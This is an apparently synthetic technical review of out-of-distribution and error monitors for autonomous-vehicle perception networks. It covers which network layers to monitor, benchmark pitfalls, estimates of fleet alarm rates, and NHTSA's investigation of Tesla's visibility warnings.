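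The experiment changes the detector and the dataset together, so we can't tell which one explains the difference between the two AUROC columns. "Middle layer" means the second backbone block in PointPillars but the first in CenterPoint, whose backbone lacks PointPillars' first block. The paper also reports one figure per test, with no spread over repeated training runs, so the 0.005 gap on KITTI is weak evidence for preferring the processed scan.

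### Adding a layer can make a monitor worse

A later study from the same group repeats the layer comparison with much stronger pooling. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, again monitored CenterPoint on nuScenes, but kept only five statistics per channel: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network reads these statistics from the last four frames. The researchers compared the first two backbone blocks with the "neck", which processes the backbone's features before the detector produces boxes:

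| Layers read | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0.661 | 84% |
| Block 2 | 0.694 | 81% |
| Neck | 0.637 | 90% |
| Blocks 1 and 2 | 0.704 | 76% |
| Block 1 and neck | 0.667 | 85% |
| Block 2 and neck | 0.685 | 83% |
| All three | 0.692 | 83% |

The neck did worst alone, and adding it to blocks 1 and 2 lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.692. Extra statistics can hurt a monitor trained on limited data because they give it more chances to learn coincidences. With all three layers, each frame has 3,200 statistics, while the training set contains only 3,040 error frames.

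Because the monitor works from statistics, its predictor needs only 1.65 million operations, about a thousandth of what the 2024 last-layer monitor used, not counting the work of computing the statistics. But when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the errors, even the best version also flags 76% of the good frames, so the researchers describe it as a supervisory signal to combine with other evidence.

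Both studies used CenterPoint on nuScenes, but the best AUROC was 0.933 in the 2024 study and 0.704 in the 2026 study. Part of the drop may come from pooling, but the studies also defined errors differently. A miss anywhere around the car counted as an error in the 2024 study. The 2026 study covered only road users in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car, and accepted a detection if its centre was within 3 metres of the true one.

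The broader definition may make the problem easier. If a detector misses each object with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, a frame with two objects contains a miss 10% of the time and a frame with 40 objects 87% of the time. A monitor that only estimated how crowded the street was would then get a good AUROC. One of the 2026 results is consistent with this. Using low detector confidence as a warning of missed objects gave an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than chance. The researchers suggest that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include at least one that the detector finds with high confidence.

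### Camera-based detectors

The group's earlier study of camera-based detectors, *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2023), used last-layer activations. It found that raw activations can contain misleading information. Its method sets all activations below a chosen percentile to zero. On BDD100K, this reduced the proportion of missed errors by 14% and improved overall performance by 3%.

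Processing the activations mostly did not help in a later test. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) compared processed and raw last-layer activations with two detectors on two datasets, and the raw activations had a slightly higher AUROC in three of the four cases. The two studies label frames differently, which may explain the change. The 2023 method learned to predict drops in mean average precision, a measure of detection quality averaged over classes, while *LFA* counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any object. On laser scans, the processing has almost no effect because almost all the activations are already zero.

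Keser and Knoll's own monitor takes an average-pooled vector from each of ResNet-50's four stages and learns how much weight to give each one. With the object detector Faster R-CNN, this raised the AUROC on KITTI to 0.842, from 0.793 with the last layer alone. A plain average in place of the learned weights still gave 0.820, so just over half of the gain came from including the earlier stages.

The learned weights differed between datasets, with stage 2 receiving half the weight on KITTI and stage 3 receiving 67% on BDD100K. Stage 1 received almost none on either. Keser and Knoll suggest that BDD100K's varied weather and light make low-level features less dependable. This fits the AUROC formula above, because a given change in brightness is harder to detect when brightness already varies widely between normal frames.

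These weights are only indirect evidence about the layers, because Keser and Knoll did not test the first three stages separately. The last-layer comparison is also unclear, because the paper says in one place that the baseline applies global average pooling and in another that it feeds the unpooled maps to a ResNet-18. If the second description is right, the gain over the last layer may come partly from the different pooling and classifier.

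A simpler monitor was often nearly as good as the four-stage one. On BDD100K with DETR, a transformer-based detector, a monitor that read only the output confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.774 for the last layer and 0.805 for the four-stage monitor. As with LaneSegNet, anyone proposing to read internal layers should first test a monitor that reads only the output.

### A layer test on lung scans

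The most striking result about layers comes from a medical study, in which González and colleagues monitored a network that marks Covid-19 damage in lung scans. Their monitor measured the Mahalanobis distance between a new scan's activations and the training activations. They tested it on two kinds of shift: scans from other datasets, and copies of the normal test scans altered with blur, noise, other artefacts or changes of shape.

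The network's encoder compresses the scan, and its decoder expands the result into a labelled scan. A monitor reading the encoder's sixth block detected scans from other datasets with an AUROC of 0.96 and altered scans with an AUROC of 0.86. Reading the first block gave 0.81 and 0.21, and reading the last decoder block gave chance-level results on both.

An AUROC of 0.21 means that the altered scans usually looked *more* normal to the monitor than the originals did. It would be easy to conclude that early layers can't detect artefacts, but the paper's other figures suggest a different problem. The researchers set the threshold to accept at least 95% of training scans, and they define detection error as

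$$\text{Error} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{share of ID scans rejected}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{share of OOD scans accepted}).$$

On altered scans, the first-block monitor had an error of 0.70 and accepted 40% of the OOD scans, so it must have rejected 2 × 0.70 − 0.40, or 100%, of the normal test scans. The same calculation gives 99% for the other-dataset test, compared with about 14% for the sixth block. The first-block monitor had apparently fitted the training scans so closely that it classed even new scans from the same source as abnormal.

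Pooling may have contributed to the first block's poor results. The researchers repeatedly averaged neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 remained, and the first block needed more rounds of averaging because its maps are much larger than the sixth block's. The test therefore changed both the layer and the amount of pooling. The first block might have done better with a different score or pooling method.

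Other evidence supports monitoring a layer only slightly further back from the output. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a whole batch of small images had shifted. Moving from the last fully connected layer to the third from last raised the detection rate from 51.9% to 56.4% on handwritten digits and from 44.9% to 53.7% on clothing. These are all late layers in a small classifier, so the result is weak evidence about the early layers of a driving network.

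### Depth, segmentation, detection and steering

Perception networks for different tasks produce different kinds of output, so their monitors turn activations into frame scores in different ways:

| Task and example | What the monitor reads | How it scores a frame | What error could cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, Christidis and colleagues | one encoder layer and the depth map | average difference per pixel | an obstacle placed at the wrong distance |
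| Segmentation, Henriksson and colleagues | class probabilities at each pixel | keeps a separate score for each pixel | a wrong label, such as road in place of pavement |
| Object detection, Hashemi and colleagues | last hidden layers | share of neurons outside their usual range | a missed or false object |
| Steering, SelfOracle | camera image | average error of the rebuilt image | leaving the road or hitting something |

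The depth example comes from Thessaloniki. Christidis, Charalampakis and colleagues, in *Distribution Shift Detection in Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Systems*, started with Monodepth2, a network that estimates distances from a single camera image. They then trained a second network to reproduce its depth map from the activations of one of its encoder layers. Both networks learned only from KITTI, so the researchers expected them to agree on KITTI frames and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If $D$ is Monodepth2's depth map and $\tilde{D}$ is the copy, the novelty score is

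$$s = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\left|D(i,j) - \tilde{D}(i,j)\right|.$$

They trained five versions of the second network, one reading the camera image and four reading successive encoder layers. KITTI frames were ID, and frames from Cityscapes or from DDAD, another driving dataset, were OOD. These are the AUROCs:

| Input to the second network | DDAD | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 0.780 | 0.849 |
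| Layer 1 | 0.757 | 0.856 |
| Layer 2 | 0.886 | 0.906 |
| Layer 3 | 0.939 | 0.898 |
| Layer 4 | 0.858 | 0.789 |

Performance peaks at layer 2 or 3 and falls at the deepest layer, which did worse than the plain image on Cityscapes. The laser-scan studies also favour a middle layer, although the monitor and its purpose are quite different.

In this test, image resizing adds to the usual difficulties of comparing datasets. The researchers scaled every image to 640 × 192 pixels, which is close to KITTI's proportions. Cityscapes images are only twice as wide as they are high, so unless the researchers cropped them first, which the paper doesn't mention, cars and people would appear about 40% flatter relative to their width. The monitor might then have detected this distortion rather than the new city.

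The labels also record only which dataset a frame came from, not whether its depth map was wrong. KITTI and DDAD both include laser measurements, so the researchers could have compared the novelty score with the depth error, as Hell and colleagues did with their depth network in CARLA. Likelihood regret and SSD beat image reconstruction in CARLA but did worse than it in the KITTI and DDAD study, so a monitor's ranking can change even when the task stays the same.

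For object detection, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, adapted a method originally designed for classifiers. The classifier version learned a separate normal range for each class, which made sense when each image contained one object. A street scene can contain dozens, and a pedestrian may affect only a few neurons, at different places in different images. Hashemi and colleagues therefore dropped the classes and learned one range for each neuron, the training average plus or minus about two standard deviations. The novelty score is the share of the monitored neurons $M$ that fall outside their range:

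$$A(x) = \frac{\left|\{i \in M : h_i(x) \notin [\mu_i - k\sigma_i,\ \mu_i + k\sigma_i]\}\right|}{|M|}.$$

They monitored PolyYolo, a detector trained on Cityscapes, and learned the ranges from 500 training images. To set the threshold, they converted each new score into a p-value using 100 calibration images, much as Ramakrishna and colleagues did in CARLA. The p-value moves in steps of 1% with 100 images, compared with 5% for the 20-image set they also tried.

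Hashemi and colleagues read the last hidden layers because earlier work on classifiers had found these more accurate. That finding may not hold for detectors, and in the laser-scan studies the last layers did worse than earlier ones. But those studies looked for missed objects, while Hashemi and colleagues looked for images from other sources, sensor noise and adversarial attacks, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

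### How a frame score hides small objects

A monitor that counts out-of-range neurons responds more strongly to shifts that affect the whole image than to local ones. If the range is about two standard deviations either side of the mean, roughly 5% of neurons fall outside it on a normal frame. An unknown object that pushed another 1% out of range would raise the share only to about 6%. Light fog that instead pushed out another 3% would raise it to about 8%, even if the detector still found every car.

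Averaging pixel scores has the same effect. Suppose the two depth maps normally differ by 0.10 at each pixel. An unfamiliar obstacle that covers 0.5% of the frame and differs by 0.90 raises the average only to 0.104, while a faint haze that raises the difference at every pixel to 0.12 raises the average to 0.12. Using the 99.8th percentile instead would reverse the ranking, with 0.90 for the obstacle and 0.12 for the haze, but would also make the monitor more sensitive to small errors at object edges.

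Christidis and colleagues found that averaging worked best among the methods they tried. This is expected when every OOD frame comes from a different dataset and differs almost everywhere. The result doesn't show that averaging would work for debris on the road.

Object detection has a further difficulty, because a missed object may leave no box to score. A monitor can average the confidence of the boxes the detector drew, but those scores don't directly measure whether it missed a pedestrian. A segmentation network assigns a label and probabilities to every pixel, including those of a pedestrian it fails to recognize. A steering network outputs a single angle, so disagreement between several copies of the network gives a frame score without pooling.

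### Which shifts matter to which task

The same frame can be shifted for one task and not for another. A dog falls outside the classes of a detector that has no class for dogs, but a depth network has no classes and only has to estimate the dog's distance correctly. Faded lane markings could cause errors in a lane-mapping network while making little difference to a pedestrian detector.

Even within one task, researchers have to decide how bad an error must be to count as a failure. Labels based on mean average precision can hide a missed car if the detector finds the rest, while labels based on any missed object treat missing a distant parked car the same as missing a pedestrian in the vehicle's path. The corridor in the 2026 laser-scan study partly addresses this, but the result still depended on the definition of failure. In a side test, the AUROC rose when the researchers required detections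 to be closer to the true position.

Missing annotations can also count against a monitor. In one of Keser and Knoll's examples, the detector correctly found distant vehicles missing from KITTI's labels. Their monitor predicted an error, which the benchmark counted as a false alarm because the detector had found every labelled object. The monitor may have been responding to the difficulty of the scene, but we can't tell from the labels alone.

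Comparisons between tasks are therefore indirect. The depth monitor's AUROC of 0.94 measures how well it detects frames from another dataset, while the 0.70 for laser scans measures how well a monitor detects that the object detector missed something. The sensors, networks, monitors and frames also differ, so the higher figure doesn't mean that depth networks are easier to monitor.

A network with one encoder shared by several tasks would allow a more direct test of the task's effect. A monitor on the shared layers gives each frame a single novelty score for all tasks. Researchers could compare that score with the depth error, the segmentation IoU and the number of missed objects on the same frames. If the score predicted depth errors but not missed objects, the difference would have to come from the task and its definition of error, since nothing else had changed.

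### Choosing the layer on the test shifts

Trying several layers on the test set and reporting the best one makes a monitor look better than it is, partly through luck. If five layers are equally good, and each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the five will be 0.023 too high on average. A larger test set reduces this error, but the best layer may still suit only the shifts in that test, which is the bigger problem.

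Christidis and colleagues chose layer 3 from its results on DDAD and Cityscapes, then compared their monitor with others on the same two datasets. The effect of this reuse can be estimated from their published figures by choosing the layer by AUROC on one dataset and testing it on the other. Choosing on DDAD would give layer 3, which scores 0.898 on Cityscapes, still 0.11 ahead of the best rival. Choosing on Cityscapes would give layer 2, which scores 0.886 on DDAD. The best rival there scored 0.878, so the lead would shrink from 0.061 to 0.009.

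The general remedy is to hold out whole types of shift. Let $A_{\ell,k}$ be the AUROC of layer $\ell$ on shift type $k$, with $K$ types in all. For each type, choose the layer that does best on the others, then score it on the type left out:

$$\ell_{-k} = \arg\max_{\ell}\ \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} A_{\ell,j}, \qquad \text{reported AUROC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{\ell_{-k},\,k}.$$

The shift types held out for testing have to differ in kind from those used to choose the layer. Testing on dense fog gives little protection if the layer was chosen on light fog, as does testing on one dataset's rain if the layer was chosen on another's. Pooling and the method of combining pixel scores should also be chosen without the held-out types, because trying four layers with three kinds of pooling already gives 12 chances to find a good result by luck.

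An ordinary validation set is very useful for choosing an error monitor's settings. The 2026 laser-scan study had 140 drives set aside for this purpose, but its layer comparison, including the choice of the "strongest" pair, uses the 150 test drives. The quoted spread of 0.003 for the best monitor covers only variation from repeated training, not from which drives were in the test set. The neck probably performed too poorly for selection to explain the result, but the gap of 0.010 between block 2 alone and the best pair is less certain.

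Learning a weight for each layer from OOD examples doesn't avoid the problem, because the weights depend on which examples are used. Krumpl and colleagues examined such a method on four blocks of a ResNet, using natural and medical images. The learned weights were largest for shallow blocks under some medical shifts, middle blocks under others and deep blocks for ImageNet. Even two OOD sets of ImageNet-style photographs produced different weights.

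Their alternative fits the monitor without OOD data. It joins the pooled vectors from all the chosen layers and finds the main directions in which the training images vary. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance along those directions multiplied by the squared length of the part of the vector that lies outside them. A frame has to be unusual in both respects to score very high. With one fixed configuration, the method had the best average AUROC over natural, medical and industrial images.

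Krumpl and colleagues aimed to detect new classes and did not test on driving, so their result doesn't show that the method would detect rain or a failing camera. The neck result from laser scans also suggests caution about joining every layer, although that monitor was trained on labelled errors and theirs was not. A driving benchmark could test the idea by fitting one monitor to the joined layers on clear frames alone, choosing a single layer for another monitor on fog and darkness, and comparing the two on rain, which was not used to build either.

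## Do benchmark results predict behaviour in deployed fleets?

Even a benchmark that holds out whole types of shift uses frames that researchers have chosen and labelled. In a fleet, meaning all the cars on public roads that carry the same system, nobody chooses the conditions and most frames never get a label. Whether benchmark results carry over to a fleet depends on three claims, which researchers could test separately:

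- The monitor that ranks highest on the benchmark also ranks highest in the fleet.
- A threshold set on benchmark frames gives the same alarm rate on the road.
- Alarms on the road come before perception errors, with enough time to react.

One of these can hold without the others. For example, the monitor that performs best on a benchmark might also perform best in the fleet but still raise five times as many alarms as expected.

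No published study appears to link a monitor's benchmark score to its record in a fleet, though manufacturers may have made the comparison privately. The table by Schotschneider and colleagues lists 16 monitors, all tested on public datasets or in simulation. About half of those tests mostly used pictures of single objects, such as handwritten digits or cropped traffic signs.

The closest evidence on ranking comes from Keser and colleagues, who found that monitors' results on synthetic rain barely predicted their order on real rain. A direct test would run several monitors on the same fleet frames and compare their order with the benchmark's. With eight monitors, Kendall's τ between the two rankings would have to reach 0.57 for the probability of such agreement by chance to be below 5%.

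### From FPR95 to alarms per hour

At the FPR95 threshold, a monitor flags 5% of normal frames. At ten frames a second, that is 1,800 of the 36,000 frames in an hour of entirely normal driving.

Precision depends on how common shifts are. If a share $\pi$ of all frames is shifted, and the monitor flags a share $d$ of the shifted frames and a share $\alpha$ of the normal ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

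Take $\alpha = 0.05$ and $d = 0.65$, which is what Grounding DINO's SwinB encoder achieved on real rain. One hour of driving then gives:

| Share of frames shifted | Shifted frames flagged | Normal frames flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11,700 | 900 | 93% |
| 10% | 2,340 | 1,620 | 59% |
| 1% | 234 | 1,782 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 23 | 1,798 | 1.3% |

The monitor, its AUROC and its FPR95 are the same in every row. Benchmarks tend to resemble the top row. For example, 70 of the 100 images in the nuImages test by Ramakrishna and colleagues were shifted. A fleet in a dry region might be closer to the third or fourth row.

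These figures count frames, and a driver would experience far fewer separate alarms because neighbouring frames look almost the same and tend to get similar scores. The 1,800 frames flagged in an hour could be 60 false alarms of three seconds each, or one three-minute alarm on a stretch of road with a low sun. FPR95 would be the same in both cases, and a benchmark made of separate images can't measure how many alarms there are or how long they last.

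Correlation between frames also limits the common remedy of raising an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. If each normal frame had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, three in a row would occur four or five times an hour. But if flagged frames come in runs of 30, the rule removes none of the 60 alarms.

Small test sets also make the alarm rate uncertain. The Cityscapes validation set has 500 images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them rejects 25. With sampling error alone, the true share of rejected frames could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%, or roughly 1,100 to 2,500 flagged frames an hour. Limiting false flags to about one frame an hour would require a threshold that rejects 0.003% of normal frames, and 500 images are too few to estimate that threshold.

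Benchmarks that use long drives can predict how a monitor will behave in a deployed fleet. If false alarms arrive independently, three hours without one would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one an hour. Showing that it is below one in a thousand hours would take 3,000 hours without a false alarm. Henriksson and colleagues set new thresholds for every image, so their published risk-coverage curves don't give an alarm rate for a fleet.

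### What changes after launch

Hodge and colleagues list causes of shift that benchmarks rarely include. A camera mounting can wear until the image shakes, and a software module designed for Celsius can receive a temperature in Fahrenheit. A car may also take a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its planned route is closed.

A lens can take months to become scratched or hazy. Most benchmarks compare clearly different conditions, and even in the simulated drives where the weather changes gradually, it does so within minutes. Suppose novelty scores on normal frames follow a bell curve, and the threshold rejects the top 5%, or 1,800 frames an hour at 10 frames a second. If haze raises the average score by half a standard deviation, the monitor rejects 12.6% of frames, or about 4,500 an hour. The same change would look minor in a benchmark, because the AUROC between clean and hazy frames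 would be only 0.64.

These extra alarms would be useful only if the haze made the network miss objects. A manufacturer could bring the alarm rate back to 5% by regularly refitting the monitor to recent frames from the fleet, but the monitor would then treat a hazy lens as normal and might give no warning when the haze became dangerous.

Software updates cause a different problem for monitors that read activations. After retraining, a neuron that used to respond to wet road may respond to something else, even if the network is just as accurate. The ranges or averages stored in the monitor then no longer match the network in the car. Hodge and colleagues describe detectors that use the network's own features as efficient but tightly coupled to it. Developers would have to refit such a monitor after each update, reset its threshold and check that the chosen layer is still suitable.

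A monitor with its own image encoder, like those of Keser and colleagues, avoids most of this work. It would still need checking if an update changed how the camera sharpens or brightens images.

Updates also make the fleet's own records harder to interpret. If alarms double in the week after an update, the cause could be the weather, the new network or the refitted monitor. Engineers could separate these causes by running the old and new versions on the same recorded drives.

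### Week-to-week shift in road tests

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much real driving changes from one week to the next. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, wanted to compare versions of self-driving software fairly, since a new version can look better only because it was tested in easier traffic. They did not test a shift monitor, and their data contains no camera frames, but it shows how much a fleet's conditions can vary.

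The main comparison worked as follows:

1. Cut the driving logs into scenarios of 10 to 15 seconds. The main dataset has about 177,000, each with another road user cutting in.
2. Use a neural network to summarise each scenario as 64 numbers, based on the road layout and the movements of the test car and up to 128 other road users.
3. Train a classifier to tell from these numbers which of two weeks, or which of two regions, a scenario came from.
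4. Measure its accuracy on new scenarios, half from each group. An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier found no difference.

The software version stayed the same within each comparison, so the differences come mainly from the surroundings. The classifier was right 53.3% of the time when telling apart different weeks in one region, and 66.5% when telling apart different regions in the same week.

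An accuracy $a$ gives a minimum for the total variation distance between the two groups, which is the largest difference in how often any one kind of event occurs in them:

$$\text{TV} \geq 2\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The distance is at least 0.067 between weeks and at least 0.33 between regions. If the distance between weeks were exactly 0.067, a monitor that used only these 64 numbers and flagged 5% of scenarios in the first week could flag anywhere from none to 11.7% in the second week with the same threshold. With a distance of 0.33, it could flag up to 38% in another region. The true distances may be larger, because a better classifier might find more differences. Camera frames could also vary more or less than traffic does.

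The researchers also looked for which scenarios had become more or less common between weeks. They found more U-turns after the test routes changed, a change in how often large vehicles cut in, and temporary road works that slowed the car. A benchmark of fog, rain and darkness contains none of these. They may be harmless for a perception network, although a lorry that cuts in close can fill much of the camera's view.

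Lu and colleagues found that a detectable shift had little effect on how the car drove. Uncomfortable driving occurred in 6.24% of scenarios in one period and 6.08% in the other. These road-test data support the objection by Guérin and colleagues that novelty is a poor proxy for error.

To correct for shifts, the researchers gave more weight to scenarios more common in the target period. For example, if U-turns made up 2% of scenarios on one day and 3% on another, each U-turn from the first day would count as 1.5. They tried this on full-day logs of about 90,000 scenarios each. The event rate was 1.10% on the first day, 1.15% on the second and 1.18% on the third. After reweighting, the estimates from the first day were within 1% of the rates on the other two.

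However, the differences between days are small enough to be due to chance. The largest was 0.08 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two days would be about 0.05 percentage points if the scenarios were independent. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method corrected a real shift.

The researchers also sorted the cut-ins into 27 groups and compared each group's share of the events that software detected in a month with its share of the problems that human operators reported over a year. The rank correlation was 0.84. Part of this agreement may only reflect group size, since common kinds of cut-in tend to have more detected events and more reported problems. A manufacturer could check a shift monitor in a similar way by comparing where it raises alarms with where operators report problems, after dividing both by how often its cars drive there.

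### Recorded images, a model car and shadow mode

Papers on monitors often use "deployment" for tests without a vehicle on a public road. *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) presents a method for monitoring a segmentation network "under deployment". The researchers work at the car-parts supplier ZF, but their tests on driving scenes used recorded images from BDD100K's segmentation set and 20 of its videos.

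Their monitor uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and which Grewal and colleagues tried on steering networks. One network was trained on daytime images and another on clear-weather images, and the monitor's uncertainty was compared with the network's actual error. The rank correlation was 0.77 at night, 0.71 in rain, 0.68 at dawn and 0.66 in snow. In the training conditions it was 0.68 for day and 0.74 for clear weather, so the relationship held up well under shift.

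This is useful evidence that uncertainty and error rise together, but it can't show that a warning comes before the error, because the labelled images are mostly unconnected single frames and the videos have no labels. The paper's claim that the method guarantees the expected performance is also too strong. With a correlation of 0.7, many frames could still have low uncertainty and a large error.

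Running the network several times on every frame is slow, so Vogt and colleagues also tried running it once on each of several consecutive frames and comparing the outputs. The uncertainty score then depends on how much the scene changes between frames. With nine frames, the average score rose from 0.065 at 30 frames a second to 0.118 at the lowest frame rate they tried. Driving faster has much the same effect as lowering the frame rate, so a threshold set on city videos could cause many false alarms on a motorway.

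Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) ran the monitor from *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* on a model car in a laboratory. One neural network detects objects in the camera image and another detects them in a laser scan. The monitor works out the area that matters for the car's current speed and steering, then checks whether the two sets of detections in that area match.

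This check on the output needs no training distribution. It could catch an object that only the camera misses, whether or not the frame looks unusual. If fog hid an object from both sensors, the lists would agree and there would be no alarm. The design also includes a "situation monitor", which is closer to a shift monitor because it checks whether the car is in a situation known from development, but the 2024 study does not test it. The evaluation of the output check was qualitative and used planned scenarios, so it provides no alarm rate for real roads.

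Shadow mode would test a monitor in conditions much closer to real use. The software runs in ordinary cars and records what it would have done, without acting. Aslam and colleagues report that Tesla announced a shadow mode after a 2016 crash in which its Autopilot system failed to detect the white side of a lorry against a bright sky.

Shadow mode could measure a shift monitor's alarm rate directly. It could also test the ranking if the cars recorded the same frames for several monitors. Testing whether alarms come before errors is harder, because someone has to find the errors. Engineers could look for moments when the driver took over or two sensors disagreed, and have people label the frames just before those moments.

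A company that uploads only the frames its monitor flags can't tell how many errors the monitor misses. To estimate that, it would also need to label a random sample of the frames the monitor accepted. Suppose a monitor flags 50,000 out of a million frames, and the network makes an error on 10% of the flagged frames and 0.5% of the others. There would be 5,000 errors among the flagged frames and 4,750 among the rest, so the monitor would miss almost half of the errors even though they are 20 times as common among the flagged frames.

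### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Some public evidence about warnings in customers' cars comes from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. FSD is a camera-only driver assistance system that the driver has to supervise.

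Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. This system may not resemble the monitors in the benchmarks. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain how it recognises an obscured view, and mentions confidence scores and sensor status as examples. Nothing in its request suggests that the system reads a network's activations.

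NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes identified by March 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed further similar crashes, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The trade publication Just Auto reports that NHTSA is examining six additional crashes.

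Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall.

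The new phase examines whether FSD detects degradation and alerts the driver with enough time to respond, according to NHTSA (2026). In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for several separate delays:

- from when an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay on or disengage
- from first detection until the driver gets an alert
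- from the alert until the system disengages

AUROC and FPR95 do not measure how soon a monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a car takes ten seconds to drive into a fog bank, and two monitors each flag 65% of the frames. One flags the first 6.5 seconds and the other flags the last 6.5. Their detection rates are identical, but the second monitor's alarm comes 3.5 seconds later. At 100 km/h, the car travels 97 metres in that time.

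In the letter, NHTSA also defines reduced visibility differently from most benchmarks. Its definition covers only conditions that the vehicle can't clear, and it notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. A monitor that flagged every rainy or dark frame would score very well on many benchmarks, but most of its alarms would be irrelevant to the problem NHTSA is investigating. NHTSA also asks Tesla which conditions the system can't recognise at all, and how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare.

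The nine crashes show that warnings failed or came too late, but not how often. NHTSA selected these cases because a crash had occurred, so they don't include the times when FSD warned the driver early or when it drove safely through glare. The agency has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which it could use to calculate a crash rate. To calculate a rate of missed warnings, it would also need to know how many times the cars met conditions such as glare. The crash count may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

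NHTSA's findings from March include no benchmark score for Tesla's system, so we can't tell from this case whether a benchmark would have predicted the crashes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September 2026 to answer eight of the questions, including those about individual crashes and internal tests. The investigation was still open when the agency issued the memo in August.

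### What safety standards and reviews ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Schotschneider and colleagues take the term "functional insufficiency" from it, meaning a weakness inherent in a system that may lead to a hazard. For example, a detector may run as designed but miss a car in fog. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

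Aslam and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are difficult to apply to perception because both depend on engineers having a complete list of requirements to test against. A perception network learns from examples instead, and nobody can write down everything a pedestrian might look like. A benchmark doesn't solve this, because its designers also have to choose which conditions to include.

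Hodge and colleagues suggest making requirements measurable by specifying a false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. FPR95 has this form, so a benchmark can supply such a number. But the number describes performance on the benchmark's frames, and the argument for a vehicle's safety has to cover the conditions it is intended to operate in.

In their account, developers start with the hazards of the whole vehicle and work out what each component must do to prevent them. For a shift monitor, this could lead to a requirement such as "at most one false alarm in ten hours of clear daytime driving, and a warning at least four seconds before the camera can no longer detect a stationary car at braking distance". Testing that requirement would take long drives and a record of when each alarm came, which most of the benchmarks don't provide.

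The evidence also has to remain valid after launch. Hodge and colleagues say that a system should keep checking its safety requirements during operation and log any violation that would undermine the original safety argument. Developers should decide in advance what the vehicle will do immediately after a monitor's alert and how engineers will later correct the cause. If the fleet's false-alarm rate were three times the rate in the safety argument, the manufacturer would have to revise the argument or change the monitor, whatever the benchmark had shown.

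### Benchmarks as screening tests

Benchmarks can still help decide which monitors to test on the road. Nobody is likely to put all 95 of Keser and colleagues' monitors in a fleet, but a benchmark can compare them quickly on the same frames, before anyone's safety depends on the result.

A benchmark can reduce road testing even if it isn't very accurate. Suppose 4 of 20 candidate monitors would work well in a fleet, and a benchmark passes three quarters of the good ones and a quarter of the others. On average, three good monitors and four poor ones pass. The manufacturer then has seven monitors to test on the road instead of 20, and the share of good ones has risen from 20% to 43%. But the benchmark has also rejected one good monitor, and a manufacturer that chose the top scorer without a road test could easily choose a poor one.

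Failing a benchmark is often more informative than passing it. A monitor that can't tell dense fog from clear weather, or that takes longer to run than the time between frames, probably isn't worth testing further. There are exceptions, such as CLIP's RN50x64, which did well on real fog but worse on dense synthetic fog, so a strict limit on the synthetic test would have excluded it. A manufacturer should therefore reject a monitor only for failures that matter on the road and also show up in real recordings.

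Engineers could then run the monitors that pass on full recorded drives from the fleet to measure how many false alarms occur per hour and how long they last. Labels based on failures, like those in the SelfOracle study, would show whether alarms tend to come before failures. Shadow mode would extend both measurements to new places, seasons and software versions. Engineers would still have to test the alarms with drivers, because nobody hears them in shadow mode, and an alarm four seconds before an error helps only if the driver can understand it and take over in that time.
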